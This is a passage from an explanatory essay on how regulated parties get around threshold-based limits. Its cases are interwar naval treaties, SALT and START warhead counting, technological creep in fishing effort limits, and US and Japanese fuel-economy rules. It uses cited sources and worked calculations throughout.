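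The same clause banned changes to the size, number or "general type of mounting" of a battleship's main guns. It did not mention how high the guns could point. A gun that points higher can fire further, so a navy could increase the range of an old battleship without adding guns or increasing their calibre. The United States at first took the clause to forbid this, but Britain did not, and the United States later changed its position.

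### Treaty cruisers

The limit for cruisers came from ships that Britain already had. The *Hawkins* class displaced a little under 10,000 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns, so a limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns let Britain keep them. Navies soon adopted this maximum as the standard size for a new cruiser, because a smaller ship might have to fight one built to the limit.

*Dodging the Treaty*, a cable report in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian in December 1924, described a cruiser designed by the naval architect Sir George Thurston. The ship kept to 10,000 tons and carried nine guns that together fired 2,246 pounds of shell, compared with 600 for a wartime light cruiser. Each shell therefore weighed about 250 pounds, which is consistent with an 8-inch gun. The comparison exaggerates the change in design because the wartime ship was much smaller. Despite the report's title, the treaty expressly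 allowed such a ship.

According to the same report, the United States was planning eight new cruisers, Japan and France six each, and Italy two. At 10,000 tons each, these 22 ships would add 220,000 tons that counted toward no national total, as much as six of the largest permitted battleships. An American officer, Captain Knox, warned that the cruisers would destroy the agreed ratios and "make a mockery of the Washington Conference". He was very probably Dudley Knox, the naval historian, who had already published a book against the treaty.

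The first American ships of the new type, *Pensacola* and *Salt Lake City*, had ten 8-inch guns and displaced about 9,100 tons. As with *Nelson*, their designers were so careful with weight that they left some of the allowance unused.

### The London Treaty of 1930

President Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to limit the smaller ships. The United States wanted about 250,000 tons of cruisers. Britain still wanted 70 cruisers, and proposed to limit the lighter kind to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. Even at that size, 70 cruisers would come to 525,000 tons, about twice the American figure, and the conference failed.

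Three years later, with budgets strained by the Depression, the governments reached an agreement in London. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps) divided cruisers into two groups at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches (155 millimetres) and limited the total tonnage of each group for the United States, Britain and Japan.

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
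|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 tons, 18 ships | 146,800 tons, 15 ships | 108,400 tons, 12 ships |
| Cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

Britain had wanted light cruisers to be small as well as lightly armed, but the treaty limited only their guns and combined tonnage, so each ship could still displace up to 10,000 tons.

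Surface warships of 600 tons or less were exempt, whatever their weapons or speed. Those between 600 and 2,000 tons were exempt only if they had no torpedoes, no gun above 6.1 inches, no more than four guns above 3 inches, and a designed speed of 20 knots or less. The exemption for these larger ships was of little use to a navy, because its conditions restricted most of what makes a small ship dangerous.

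### *Mogami* and *Brooklyn*

By 1930 Japan had used up its allowance of cruisers with 8-inch guns, and it dropped plans for more. It could still build 50,955 tons of cruisers with smaller guns. According to Navypedia, a reference site on warships, the naval staff decided the best use of this allowance was four ships of 8,500 tons, the *Mogami* class, followed by two of 8,450. Together they would total 50,900 tons, leaving 55 unused. The design started from the plans for the abandoned 8-inch cruisers and had fifteen new guns in five triple turrets, with a calibre of exactly 155 millimetres.

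Shells of similar shape weigh roughly in proportion to the cube of their diameter, so a 6.1-inch shell weighs about 44 percent as much as an 8-inch shell. A salvo from *Mogami*'s fifteen 6.1-inch guns therefore weighed about two-thirds as much as one from a cruiser with ten 8-inch guns, and smaller guns can usually fire faster. With a large hull and enough guns, a "light" cruiser could come close to the firepower of a heavy one.

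The United States built the same kind of ship. *Brooklyn*, one of the cruisers that Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) traces to the London Treaty, displaced about 10,000 tons and carried fifteen 6-inch guns. It is a clearer example of design substitution than *Mogami* because its actual displacement was close to what the Americans declared.

*Mogami*'s fifteen guns were lawful, but Japan lied about the ship's weight, declaring it as 8,500 tons. According to Military Wiki, the true design weight was 9,500 tons, and the ships displaced 11,169 tons on trials. Some of the trial figure may be fuel, which standard displacement leaves out, but the design weight alone was 1,000 tons above the declared figure.

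Even with the extra weight, the ships were overloaded and unstable, and firing the guns exposed cracks in the hull welds. The navy added bulges to the sides, which raised the displacement to 11,200 tons and cut the speed by 2 knots.

In 1939 and 1940 the navy replaced the fifteen guns with ten 8-inch guns, which raised the weight of a salvo by about half. According to NavWeaps, some of the old turrets went to the *Yamato*-class battleships, and the two later cruisers received 8-inch guns before they were finished. The rearmament broke no treaty, because Japan had given notice in 1934 and its obligations had expired at the end of 1936. A reader commenting on Naval Gazing's article about the Washington Treaty claims that *Mogami*'s turret rings were the same size as those for 8-inch turrets, which would mean that the navy had planned the change from the start. That fits the design's origin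 in an 8-inch cruiser, though the designers' papers would be better evidence.

Japan also reversed a disarmament it had carried out under the treaty. In London it had agreed to convert the battlecruiser *Hiei* into a training ship by removing its side armour and some of its guns and leaving only enough boilers for 18 knots. The navy kept the hull and rearmed the ship after Japan left the treaties. A later inspection can catch an upgrade made while a limit is in force, but in both these cases the navy waited until the limit had ended.

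### The small carrier *Ryujo*

The Washington Treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so a smaller one did not count towards the national total. In November 1929 Japan laid down *Ryujo*, planned at about 7,900 tons with a single hangar and very little armour.

Five months later the London Treaty closed the gap with a one-sentence definition that covered any surface warship designed only to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The old displacement threshold had affected a single Japanese ship. The new treaty still allowed the three main powers to fit landing decks to a quarter of their cruiser tonnage, but none of them built such a hybrid.

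While *Ryujo* was under construction, the navy doubled the number of aircraft it had to store to 48 and added a second hangar above the first. The ship's side amidships now rose 14.9 metres above the water instead of 4.6, on a narrow hull. *Ryujo* entered service in May 1933 and returned to the dockyard a year later to have ballast and bulges added. A typhoon damaged it in 1935, and after a second refit it displaced about 10,400 tons. It could operate only 37 aircraft at once. A two-hangar carrier that was safe in bad weather would not have fitted under the old 10,000-ton threshold, so the loophole was less useful than it had seemed.

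### *Tomozuru*

The 600-ton exemption lasted longer and had a much worse result. In 1931 the Japanese navy wanted a class of 1,000-ton destroyers for coastal waters but had no tonnage left for them. Kobayashi's *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru* describes the *Chidori*-class torpedo boats the navy ordered instead. The navy asked for 30 knots, three 12.7-centimetre guns and four torpedo tubes on 600 tons. Designers saved weight with light alloys and welding, and got the planned displacement down to 527 tons. Navypedia puts the armament at 22.7 percent of displacement and rates the boats as much more powerful than those France and Italy developed under the same treaty.

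When the shipyard weighed *Chidori* after its launch, the ship was 30 tons heavier than planned and its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres higher. The higher centre of gravity was the serious error because it weakened the ship's ability to right itself. A ship that heels over comes upright again because its buoyancy shifts towards the low side. For small angles, the strength of this effect depends on the ship's weight and on its metacentric height, the distance from the centre of gravity up to a point fixed by the shape of the hull. Raising the centre of gravity by 30 centimetres reduces the metacentric height by the same amount. Even after the yard added bulges, the boats had a metacentric height of only about 70 centimetres in trials condition.

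On its first trials, *Chidori* rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn, and the crew abandoned the sharper turns. It passed its trials after bulges were added to the hull. Its sister *Tomozuru* entered service on 24 February 1934. Sixteen days later, it capsized in a storm while returning from a night exercise, hit by waves whose timing nearly matched its natural roll. One hundred men died and sixteen survived. *Tomozuru* was carrying all its torpedoes and ammunition but little of the fuel and water that would have sat low in the hull and steadied it. The treaty measured a ship's weight in close to this condition.

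Kobayashi blames the people who demanded such heavy weapons and the shipbuilders who agreed. The treaty was also a cause, since without it the navy would have built its 1,000-ton destroyers. But other navies could use the same exemption without arming their boats so heavily. After the disaster, Japan gave the boats lighter guns and removed two of the four torpedo tubes. Military Wiki lists the rebuilt class at 600 tons, exactly the limit for the exemption.

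Other ships also grew when the navy made them safe.

| Ship or class | Limit that mattered | Planned or declared | After rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mogami* | Share of Japan's cruiser total | 8,500 tons declared, 9,500 designed | 11,200 tons |
| *Ryujo* | 10,000 tons | 7,900 tons | 10,400 tons |
| *Chidori* and *Tomozuru* | 600 tons | 527 tons | 600 tons |
| *Hatsuharu* destroyers | 1,500 tons | 1,490 tons | 1,715 tons |

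The London Treaty let navies use only 16 percent of their destroyer tonnage for ships over 1,500 tons, so the *Hatsuharu* class had come in just under 1,500 tons. According to Navypedia, the rebuilt ships carried 84 tons of ballast, had lost a set of torpedo tubes and could reach only 33.3 knots. Even where nobody had lied about the original figures for all these ships, the navy had achieved their fighting power by using up safety margins, which the treaties did not measure.

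### The Fourth Fleet Incident

On 26 September 1935 a typhoon struck Japanese ships on manoeuvres about 250 miles off the Sanriku coast. Huge waves broke the bows off the destroyers *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri* and damaged many other ships. An inquiry concluded that the hulls were too weak, and the navy worked until the end of 1938 to strengthen its ships.

Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident* gives the treaties as one reason, since they pushed Japan to demand more from each ship. The link is less direct than with *Tomozuru*. The two broken destroyers belonged to a class that had been in service for seven years, so their designers had finished before the London Treaty first limited destroyers. At most, the designers were using small ships to make up for the Washington limits on battleships. There was also a more ordinary failure to act on a warning. In July an officer had found wrinkles in the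 hull of a ship of the same class and recommended that the navy reconsider sending the others on the manoeuvres. His superior refused, for fear of embarrassment, and strengthened only that ship.

### False declarations

People at the time often did not distinguish cheating from lawful designs. *Mass Production*, a 1933 newspaper report, repeated a claim that Japan was building secret warships beyond the London limits, then described new "pocket" destroyers of 600 tons. Secret warships would have breached the treaty, but it allowed any number of 600-ton ships.

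The governments had to tell each other the standard displacement, length, width and draught (depth in the water) of each new ship, but nobody had a right to inspect it, so a government could hide extra weight by misreporting only the draught. An identification sheet from the US Division of Naval Intelligence (1942), whose details match *Mogami*, gives a waterline length of 630 feet, a width of 59 feet 9 inches and a draught of 14 feet 9 inches. A solid box of that size would displace about 15,900 tons. A cruiser's hull fills a little over half of such a box, so the dimensions are consistent with the official 8,500 tons. At 9,500 tons the ship would have floated roughly a foot and a half deeper. But the sheet also lists 2,400 tons of fuel, enough to push the ship down by about three feet, so an observer in a harbour could not easily tell whether extra depth came from undeclared steel or from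 fuel.

*Unfit for the Sea*, a press report from 1938, still gave the class's displacement as 8,500 tons and repeated a British officer's claim that each ship had lost a turret to make it stable. In fact, the ships had kept all five turrets and been widened. By October 1942, American intelligence estimated their true displacement at 14,000 tons.

Naval Gazing suggests that a government could conceal an excess of perhaps 30 percent before the size of the ship gave it away. Italy and Germany also cheated, but Naval Gazing's article on interwar diplomacy argues that facing an enemy "10,000-ton" cruiser of 12,000 tons was still much better than facing the 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns that the enemy might have built without a treaty. The same argument applies to lawful redesigns, because a rule with known loopholes can still exclude the most dangerous designs.

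### Whether naval limitation succeeded

Knox's complaint of 1924 turned out to be partly right, because navies did compete in cruisers once they could no longer compete in battleships. The London Treaty eventually allowed the three main powers 45 cruisers with 8-inch guns, totaling 435,200 tons, or almost a third of their 1,365,000-ton limit for capital ships. When the treaty limited cruisers and destroyers as well, Japan turned to fifteen-gun light cruisers and 600-ton torpedo boats.

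But the new competition was on a smaller scale. Adding more 8-inch guns could not make a cruiser do the work of a battleship, because the guns were too small to pierce thick armour and the ship was too light to carry it. Guns of 8 and 6 inches were close substitutes, but cruisers and battleships were not. The treaties were most effective at limiting battleships. The five powers laid down only two between 1922 and 1931, Britain's *Nelson* and *Rodney*. At *Nelson*'s cost of about £225 a ton, the four battlecruisers that Britain cancelled would have cost roughly £43 million, compared with £15 million for the two battleships it built.

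It is harder to know how much of this saving the treaty caused. Naval Gazing calls the treaties a successful effort to halt the arms race, but also argues that the American and British governments would not have tolerated another race anyway, and that fleets without the treaties would probably not have been much larger. If so, the treaty mostly formalized what those tired governments were about to do, though this seems less true of Japan, which was building as fast as it could in 1921. Japan's economy was 18 percent the size of America's, and the treaty allowed it 60 percent of America's tonnage. If Japan had kept building, it is hard to imagine Congress or Parliament not responding. The treaty let each government stop without relying on the others to run out of money soon. It probably affected the size of individual ships more than their number, since only cost and dock space limited the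 battlecruisers and 18-inch guns that Britain was already designing.

The London Treaty extended the ten-year building pause by five years, and by the time it ended, the pause had badly hurt Britain's private battleship builders. Admiral Beatty, one of the British delegates at Washington, had asked for slow, continuous building instead, but lost the argument.

The treaties eventually failed because Japan no longer wanted them. At the next London conference, it demanded parity and walked out when it did not get it. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in 1936 without any national totals. It limited new cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns, and banned capital ships of less than 17,500 tons so that nobody could build a heavy cruiser and call it a capital ship. It would also have limited battleship guns to 14 inches if Japan and Italy had signed by April 1937, but they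 did not. Escalator clauses released the signatories from a limit if an outsider exceeded it. In June 1938 they used one to raise the maximum size of a battleship to 45,000 tons, close to that of the battlecruisers Britain had ordered in 1921.

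## Limits on missile launchers and fishing boats, 1970s to 1990s

The interwar naval treaties gave no navy the right to check another's tonnage. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union chose to limit nuclear missile launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes), which each side could count by satellite. But the damage a launcher can do depends on how many warheads its missile carries, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Governments had a similar problem when they tried to protect fish stocks by limiting boats and days at sea, because a boat can catch more in a day as its equipment improves.

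### SALT I and multiple warheads

The 1972 agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) and ran for five years. According to Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021), neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could start building more fixed launchers on land. The United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union about 1,618, including some under construction. Each side could add submarine launchers, up to 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but beyond a base level it had to dismantle an older launcher for each new one.

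When each land-based missile carried one warhead, the number of launchers was a fair proxy for the number of warheads. This stopped being true with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads on a small final stage, which changes course slightly before releasing each one so that they fall on separate targets. The American Minuteman III carried three. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month of the signing, projected that the Minuteman III would raise the number of warheads on Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new silos.

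| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on land and submarines, 1972 | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Strategic warheads, mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Strategic warheads, September 1977 | 8,400 | 3,300 |
| Strategic warheads, January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

The limit on launchers held up well. At the end of 1987 the Soviet Union had about 2,360 launchers, almost the same number as in 1972, but by then they carried roughly 10,100 warheads. The warhead figures are unclassified American estimates and include weapons on bombers.

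The United States was already working on MIRVs before the agreement, so they were not a response to it. According to an interview in the archive of the broadcaster WGBH, the United States had already tested them when the two governments were considering a ban, while the Soviet Union had not begun testing. In the figures from Historical Statistics of the United States, warheads on American land-based missiles rose by 210 every year from 1969 to 1973, both before and after the signing. Warheads on submarines doubled, from 1,630 to 3,276, in the two years up to 1972. These figures show no sign that the freeze sped up the American program. The United States had no plans to build more silos, and the agreement it accepted did not limit MIRVs.

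Accounts differ on whether American leaders understood the consequences of MIRVs. Henry Kissinger, who led the negotiations for President Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about MIRVs a few years earlier. Arms Control Wonk (2016) says this statement lacked candor and argues that every key participant knew warhead numbers would rise sharply. A working paper, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, argues instead that Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs to restore American superiority but misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would develop its own. This account seems more plausible, since a government can foresee an increase in warheads and still expect to stay ahead.

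Soviet missiles were larger, so they could carry more warheads. According to Rowny, an American general who opposed the next SALT treaty, the three new Soviet types had four, six and ten warheads. The 1972 agreement tried to restrict missile size. Neither side could convert a launcher for light missiles into one for heavy missiles, or increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 percent. But the two delegations never agreed on what a heavy missile was, and making a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper would increase its volume by 52 percent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52).

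MIRVs also changed what equal numbers of launchers meant. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use all 1,000 missiles to destroy 500 silos. With ten per missile, 200 missiles could destroy all 1,000 silos. Kissinger made this argument in Time in 1983, in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, and concluded that multiple warheads were making the SALT approach obsolete.

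### START I's counting rules

Negotiators first tried limiting the number of launchers for missiles with MIRVs, and in 1974 they provisionally agreed on a maximum of 1,320. Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so the 1979 treaty, SALT II, counted launchers by type. Under the rule, which Law Insider's *Agreed Statement* quotes, if a country had tested a launcher with a MIRVed missile, all its launchers of that type counted toward the limit. Each launcher still counted only once, whether its missile carried three warheads or ten.

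The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, extended the idea to warheads. The two sides assigned each type of missile a number of warheads, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that number, regardless of how many it actually carried. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the treaty allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. Within those limits, each side could have 154 heavy missiles with 1,540 warheads, or ten each.

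This fixed the main fault of SALT I. A country that wanted another ten-warhead missile now had to use ten warheads of its allowance. The treaty also banned testing a missile with more warheads than the number counted for its type. The other side could observe flight tests, and few generals would rely on an untested load, so verification did not require opening every missile. A separate limit of 3,600 tonnes on total throw-weight, the weight that the missiles could lift towards their targets, restricted how much a country could gain from bigger missiles.

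The count still differed from the real number of weapons. START I had a separate, more generous rule for bombers, and one contemporary estimate was that the United States would keep about 9,000 strategic weapons under a limit of 6,000. The 2010 New START treaty counts each bomber as one warhead. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* pointed out that because of this rule the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. The number of warheads is also a proxy for military strength, since an accurate warhead can destroy a silo that a less accurate one would miss. Rowny says that the Soviet Union caught up in accuracy during the SALT years.

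Taking a warhead out of service does not destroy it. In its 2002 negotiations with Russia, the United States refused any counting rule that would have required it to eliminate these warheads, because it wanted to be able to put them back (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

Nuclear arsenals shrank under START I, but it's hard to say how well the treaty's counting rules would have restrained a country determined to build more weapons. The Soviet Union dissolved five months after the signing, and neither side was trying to expand its arsenal.

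### What fishing limits leave out

Many governments have limited the number of fishing boats, their length or tonnage, or the days they may spend at sea. These are all inputs to fishing, and an owner can add others that the rule doesn't limit. Under a limit on days at sea, a more powerful winch lets the crew set and haul the gear more often each day. Counting each setting of the gear removes that advantage, but the owner can then use a longer net. *Section 3* (2025), a chapter of the UK government's fishing statistics, reports effort in kilowatt-days, the engine's power multiplied by the days at sea. This measure includes engine power but leaves out nets, electronics and the skipper's skill.

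Marchal and colleagues interviewed people in French, Danish and Basque fleets about how their gear and boats had changed over several decades. *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality* suggests that features outside the usual measures of effort may have a substantial effect on catches, including the length of net a boat uses each day, the size of its crew and its number of winch drums. French and Danish trawlers had also gradually adopted twin trawls, which let one boat pull two nets.

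Other researchers have measured the effect of a single device. In Australia's northern prawn fishery, Robins and colleagues (1997), cited in Hoyle's review *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE* (2024), compared trawlers with and without satellite navigation (GPS). A GPS alone raised a boat's fishing power by 4 percent. Adding a plotter, which draws the boat's track on a chart, raised the gain over a boat with neither device to 7 percent in the first year, 9 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third, as the crew learned to use it. *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery* (2022) describes a field experiment with old and new traps in a European lobster fishery. A limit on the number of traps would treat old and new traps as equal, but after adjusting for depth and location, the researchers estimated a catch of 0.28 lobsters for an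 old wooden trap and 0.75 for a wooden trap with an inner chamber that made escape harder.

These studies do not show that effort limits caused owners to buy the equipment. Most skippers would want a GPS under any rule, just as the United States would have built MIRVs without SALT I.

### How quickly a fixed effort limit weakens

Fisheries scientists call this growth in fishing power *technological creep*. Palomares and Pauly (2019) reviewed 51 estimates, most of them between 2 and 4 percent a year. The University of British Columbia, where they did the research, gives an average of 2 percent, which doubles a boat's fishing power every 35 years. Studies of short periods found faster growth, and the two researchers fitted a formula to the pattern:

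yearly growth in percent = 13.8 × (years studied)^−0.511

The formula gives about 4.3 percent for a ten-year study and 1.3 percent for a hundred-year one. They suggest that scientists tend to publish short studies when an effective new device has just arrived, which would make the short-study estimates too high. Hoyle adds that estimates from long studies are probably too low, because they miss devices added to existing boats and crews' growing knowledge.

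Later estimates differ. In *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017*, Rousseau, Blanchard and colleagues (2024) estimate an average of 3.5 percent, with 1.4 percent for industrial fleets and 5 percent for small-scale ones. An earlier global model, in *A coupled human-Earth model perspective on long-term trends* (2017), best reproduced twentieth-century catches with growth of about 5 percent, though some of that growth came from more efficient kinds of fishing replacing less efficient ones.

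If fishing power grows at a rate *g* a year, a fleet that fishes the same number of days each year has (1 + *g*)^*t* times its original fishing power after *t* years. The last column of the table shows how far a limit of 200 days a year would have to fall over 20 years to keep fishing power constant.

| Yearly growth | Fishing power after 10 years | After 20 years | Years to double | Days allowed after 20 years |
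|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 1.15 | 1.32 | 50 | 151 |
| 2% | 1.22 | 1.49 | 35 | 135 |
| 3.5% | 1.41 | 1.99 | 20 | 101 |
| 5% | 1.63 | 2.65 | 14 | 75 |

A fixed threshold for AI training compute weakens in the same way as developers learn to reach a given capability with less compute.

### Catch quotas

A catch quota limits the weight of fish that a fleet or boat may land. Better sonar makes the fish cheaper to catch but does not let the owner sell more. If the government sets only a fleet-wide total and closes the fishery once the fleet reaches it, each skipper still has a reason to buy a faster boat and take a larger share before the closure. Dividing the total into individual quotas removes that reason.

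Quotas on landings create a new gap, because they don't count fish thrown overboard. Suppose a boat has a quota of 10 tonnes, large fish sell for £4 a kilogram and small ones for £2, and half the catch by weight is small. If the crew keeps everything, the landed fish sell for £30,000. If the crew throws back the small fish and keeps fishing until it has 10 tonnes of large ones, they sell for £40,000, but the boat has caught 20 tonnes and many of the discarded fish will die. This practice, called high-grading, is close to design substitution where discarding is legal. Landing fish in secret or reporting them as another species is false declaration, which is hard to measure. Estimates of unreported catch have fallen since the mid-1990s, but *Casting light on the workings of illegal fishing markets* (2026) notes that more of the illegal catch may now be passing as legal.

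Technological creep can also distort the quota itself. Scientists often judge the size of a stock from catch rates, using the relation

catch per day = *q* × density of fish

where *q* is the share of the stock that one day's fishing removes. If the stock halves over 20 years while *q* grows by 3.5 percent a year, the catch per day ends at 0.5 × 1.99, or 99.5 percent of its original level. Anyone who assumes a constant *q* will see a healthy stock and may set the quota about twice as high as it should be. Hoyle finds that ignoring creep usually makes estimates of the stock too optimistic, and advises scientists to test a range of growth rates, since zero is rarely plausible.

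### Lowering the number over time

Counting warheads or landed fish measures more directly what a rule is meant to restrain, but it requires more inspection than counting silos or boats. A government can also keep the easier count and lower the limit. START I did both. According to the treaty text in Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START I Treaty*, the limit on missile warheads fell from 6,750 at the end of the second phase to 4,900 at the end of the third, seven years after the treaty took effect. Those cuts were meant to shrink the arsenals, whereas in a fishery part of each cut only offsets improvements in equipment.

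Between 2005 and 2023, effort by British boats over 10 metres long fell by about 34 percent in kilowatt-days. If fishing power per kilowatt-day grew by 1.4 percent a year, as Rousseau and colleagues estimate for industrial fleets, total fishing power fell by about 15 percent. If it grew by 3.2 percent a year, as Eigaard and colleagues estimate in *Technological Development and Fisheries Management* (2014), total fishing power rose by about 16 percent. Both rates are plausible, so it is uncertain whether total fishing power fell or rose.

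A schedule based on an average rate also treats boats unequally. An owner who has bought no new equipment loses as many fishing days as one who has just installed better sonar, which gives the first owner a reason to buy the sonar too.

The alternative is to restrict the technology directly. Hoyle cites a study of the Dutch herring fisheries from the sixteenth to the nineteenth centuries, where the law prevented technical change. The study found almost no innovation in more than 300 years.

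## Fuel-economy and emissions thresholds for vehicles, 1975 to 2026

Regulators test and record nearly every new car model, so researchers can measure responses to a rule much more precisely for cars than for warships or fishing boats. The evidence is clearest in Japan, where a car's fuel-economy target changes at specific weights. It is much weaker on the most familiar question of how far American fuel-economy rules caused the rise of the SUV.

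### Cars and light trucks in the United States

Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975, after an oil crisis. The average new American car then got about 13.5 miles per gallon (mpg), according to the Mackinac Center, a think tank. Each company's new cars had to average at least 18 mpg in 1978 and 27.5 mpg by 1985, or the company faced a fine.

Pickups, vans and SUVs generally counted as light trucks, which had their own, lower standard from model year 1979. That standard had reached only 20.7 mpg by 1996. Congress then prohibited any increase until December 2001, according to the Annual Energy Outlook's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards for Light Trucks*.

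Suppose a company sells equal numbers of a small car that gets 32 mpg and a large station wagon that gets 21. Over 100 miles they use 3.13 and 4.76 gallons. The average is 3.94 gallons, or 25.4 mpg, so the company fails the 27.5 mpg standard. If it replaces the wagon with an SUV that also gets 21 mpg, its customers burn as much fuel as before, but its cars now average 32 and its light trucks 21, and both fleets pass.

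An SUV can move between the car and truck categories with little redesign. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2026), an SUV generally counts as a truck if it has four-wheel drive or a gross weight above 6,000 pounds, while other SUVs count as cars. Two versions of the same model can therefore be subject to different standards.

For decades, CAFE also exempted vehicles with a gross weight rating above 8,500 pounds. The manufacturer sets this rating, which is the most a vehicle may weigh when loaded, so a stronger suspension could help a large SUV qualify for the exemption. Ford's Excursion, introduced for model year 2000, was exempt. But few families wanted a vehicle that big, and the light-truck category mattered far more.

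### How much of the shift to SUVs the rules caused

Light trucks grew from under 20 percent of American passenger vehicles in 1980 to about 40 percent in 1995. In *The Regulation of Fuel Economy and the Demand for "Light Trucks"* (1997), the economist Paul Godek argues that the car standard increased demand for them. The Wilson Quarterly's *Unsafe at Any Speed?* reports Godek's estimate that the regulation caused about half of the increase, or roughly ten percentage points. As carmakers made their cars smaller, buyers who wanted a heavy vehicle could buy a light truck instead. On these figures, the extra light trucks had added about 300 pounds to the average vehicle by 1995, cancelling three-quarters of the weight reduction the standards would otherwise have achieved.

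Any such estimate depends on a judgement about what Americans would have bought without the standards, and no comparable group of American buyers was exempt from them. Inflation-adjusted fuel prices also fell in the 1980s, which would have made heavy vehicles more attractive under any rule.

Trucks have gained much more of the market since then. Under the regulatory definitions, they made up 66 percent of new vehicles in model year 2024, and SUVs classed as trucks made up half of all production. No estimate like Godek's exists for this later shift, but Resources for the Future, a research institute, has compared the value of the credits with what buyers would pay. At 2022 credit values, a manufacturer that turned a car into a light truck gained about $3,100 in compliance credits, which it could use or sell. Buyers would pay about $8,900 more for all-wheel drive, one of the features that can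 qualify a car as a truck. A much larger vehicle earned credits worth $2,700, and buyers would pay $12,000 more for it.

These numbers suggest that demand was the stronger force, but they don't measure how much of the shift each force caused. If the conversion costs a manufacturer $10,000 per vehicle, the $8,900 from buyers would not cover it, but another $3,100 in credits would make it profitable. The credits change the decision only for models that cost between $8,900 and $12,000 to convert. If many models are in that range, the rule could have a large effect even though buyers offer more money. The credit values are also somewhat high because they leave out the fuel economy that a vehicle usually loses when it becomes larger or gains all-wheel drive.

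Greene, in *Why CAFE Worked*, views the standards much more favourably. He credits them with most of the near doubling of car fuel economy between 1975 and 1984, and with a gain of more than 50 percent for light trucks. He argues that critics greatly exaggerated the side effects, because manufacturers met the standards mainly with better technology. This is compatible with Godek's finding, since a rule can save a lot of fuel and still lose part of the saving when buyers move into a less strictly regulated category. In 2023 the EPA estimated that larger vehicles and the shift to trucks had raised average emission rates by about 10 percent. Average fuel economy still rose by 41 percent between model years 2004 and 2024.

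In February 2026 the EPA eliminated its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, which had also been weaker for trucks. The White House's *Savings from the Corporate Average Fuel Economy CAFE Standards Reset* (2025) had argued against the separate fuel-economy standards set in 2024, describing them as an implicit mandate for electric vehicles. If regulation stops favoring trucks and they keep gaining market share, that would support the view that buyers were the main cause of the shift toward trucks. It will take some years to find out, since manufacturers redesign a typical vehicle only about every five years.

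### Bunching at tax and weight thresholds

The response to a notch, a threshold where a small change in a rating causes a jump in tax or in the figure on a label, can be estimated from the products on either side of it, unlike the response in the light-truck share. The United States has two kinds of notch in fuel economy. The Gas Guzzler Tax on inefficient cars rises in steps, starting at $1,000 for a car rated just below 22.5 mpg. Fuel-economy labels show whole numbers, so a small improvement can raise the displayed figure by a full mile per gallon. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found evidence that carmakers precisely adjust their ratings at both kinds of notch to get the lower tax or the higher label figure.

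Japan's fuel-economy standards set targets by weight class, with easier targets for heavier classes. Each company's cars must meet the average of their targets, weighted by sales. Under the schedule that applied until 2010, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for one at 1,520. A 1,500-kilogram car that got 12 kilometres per litre would therefore count against its maker. Adding 20 kilograms of equipment would make it count in the maker's favour, even if the extra weight slightly increased its fuel use.

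In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2014), Ito and Sallee measured how often this happened. They grouped every vehicle version sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,170 to 1,710 a year, into 10-kilogram weight bins and counted the versions in each. They then estimated what the counts would have been without the thresholds.

They first fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins that start at a threshold. At 1,520 kilograms, their final curve implies about 104 versions between 2001 and 2008, but there were about 389, an excess of 285.

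Since the rule rewards added weight, Ito and Sallee assumed that the extra versions came from the lighter bins on the same step, between 1,270 and 1,520 kilograms. They put the 285 extra versions back into those bins, adding more where the actual count was low compared with the curve. This raised the curve and slightly changed the estimate at the threshold, so they repeated the calculation until the results stopped changing. The bins that had lost versions were on average 115 kilograms below the threshold, which is the estimate of added weight.

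| Weight threshold (kg) | Target below and above it (km per litre) | Actual count ÷ estimated count | Average added weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 18.8 and 17.9 | 2.1 | 52 |
| 1,020 | 17.9 and 16.0 | 2.4 | 104 |
| 1,270 | 16.0 and 13.0 | 2.5 | 147 |
| 1,520 | 13.0 and 10.5 | 3.8 | 115 |
| 1,770 | 10.5 and 8.9 | 3.5 | 129 |
| 2,020 | 8.9 and 7.8 | 8.5 | 121 |
| 2,270 | 7.8 and 6.4 | 2.5 | 138 |

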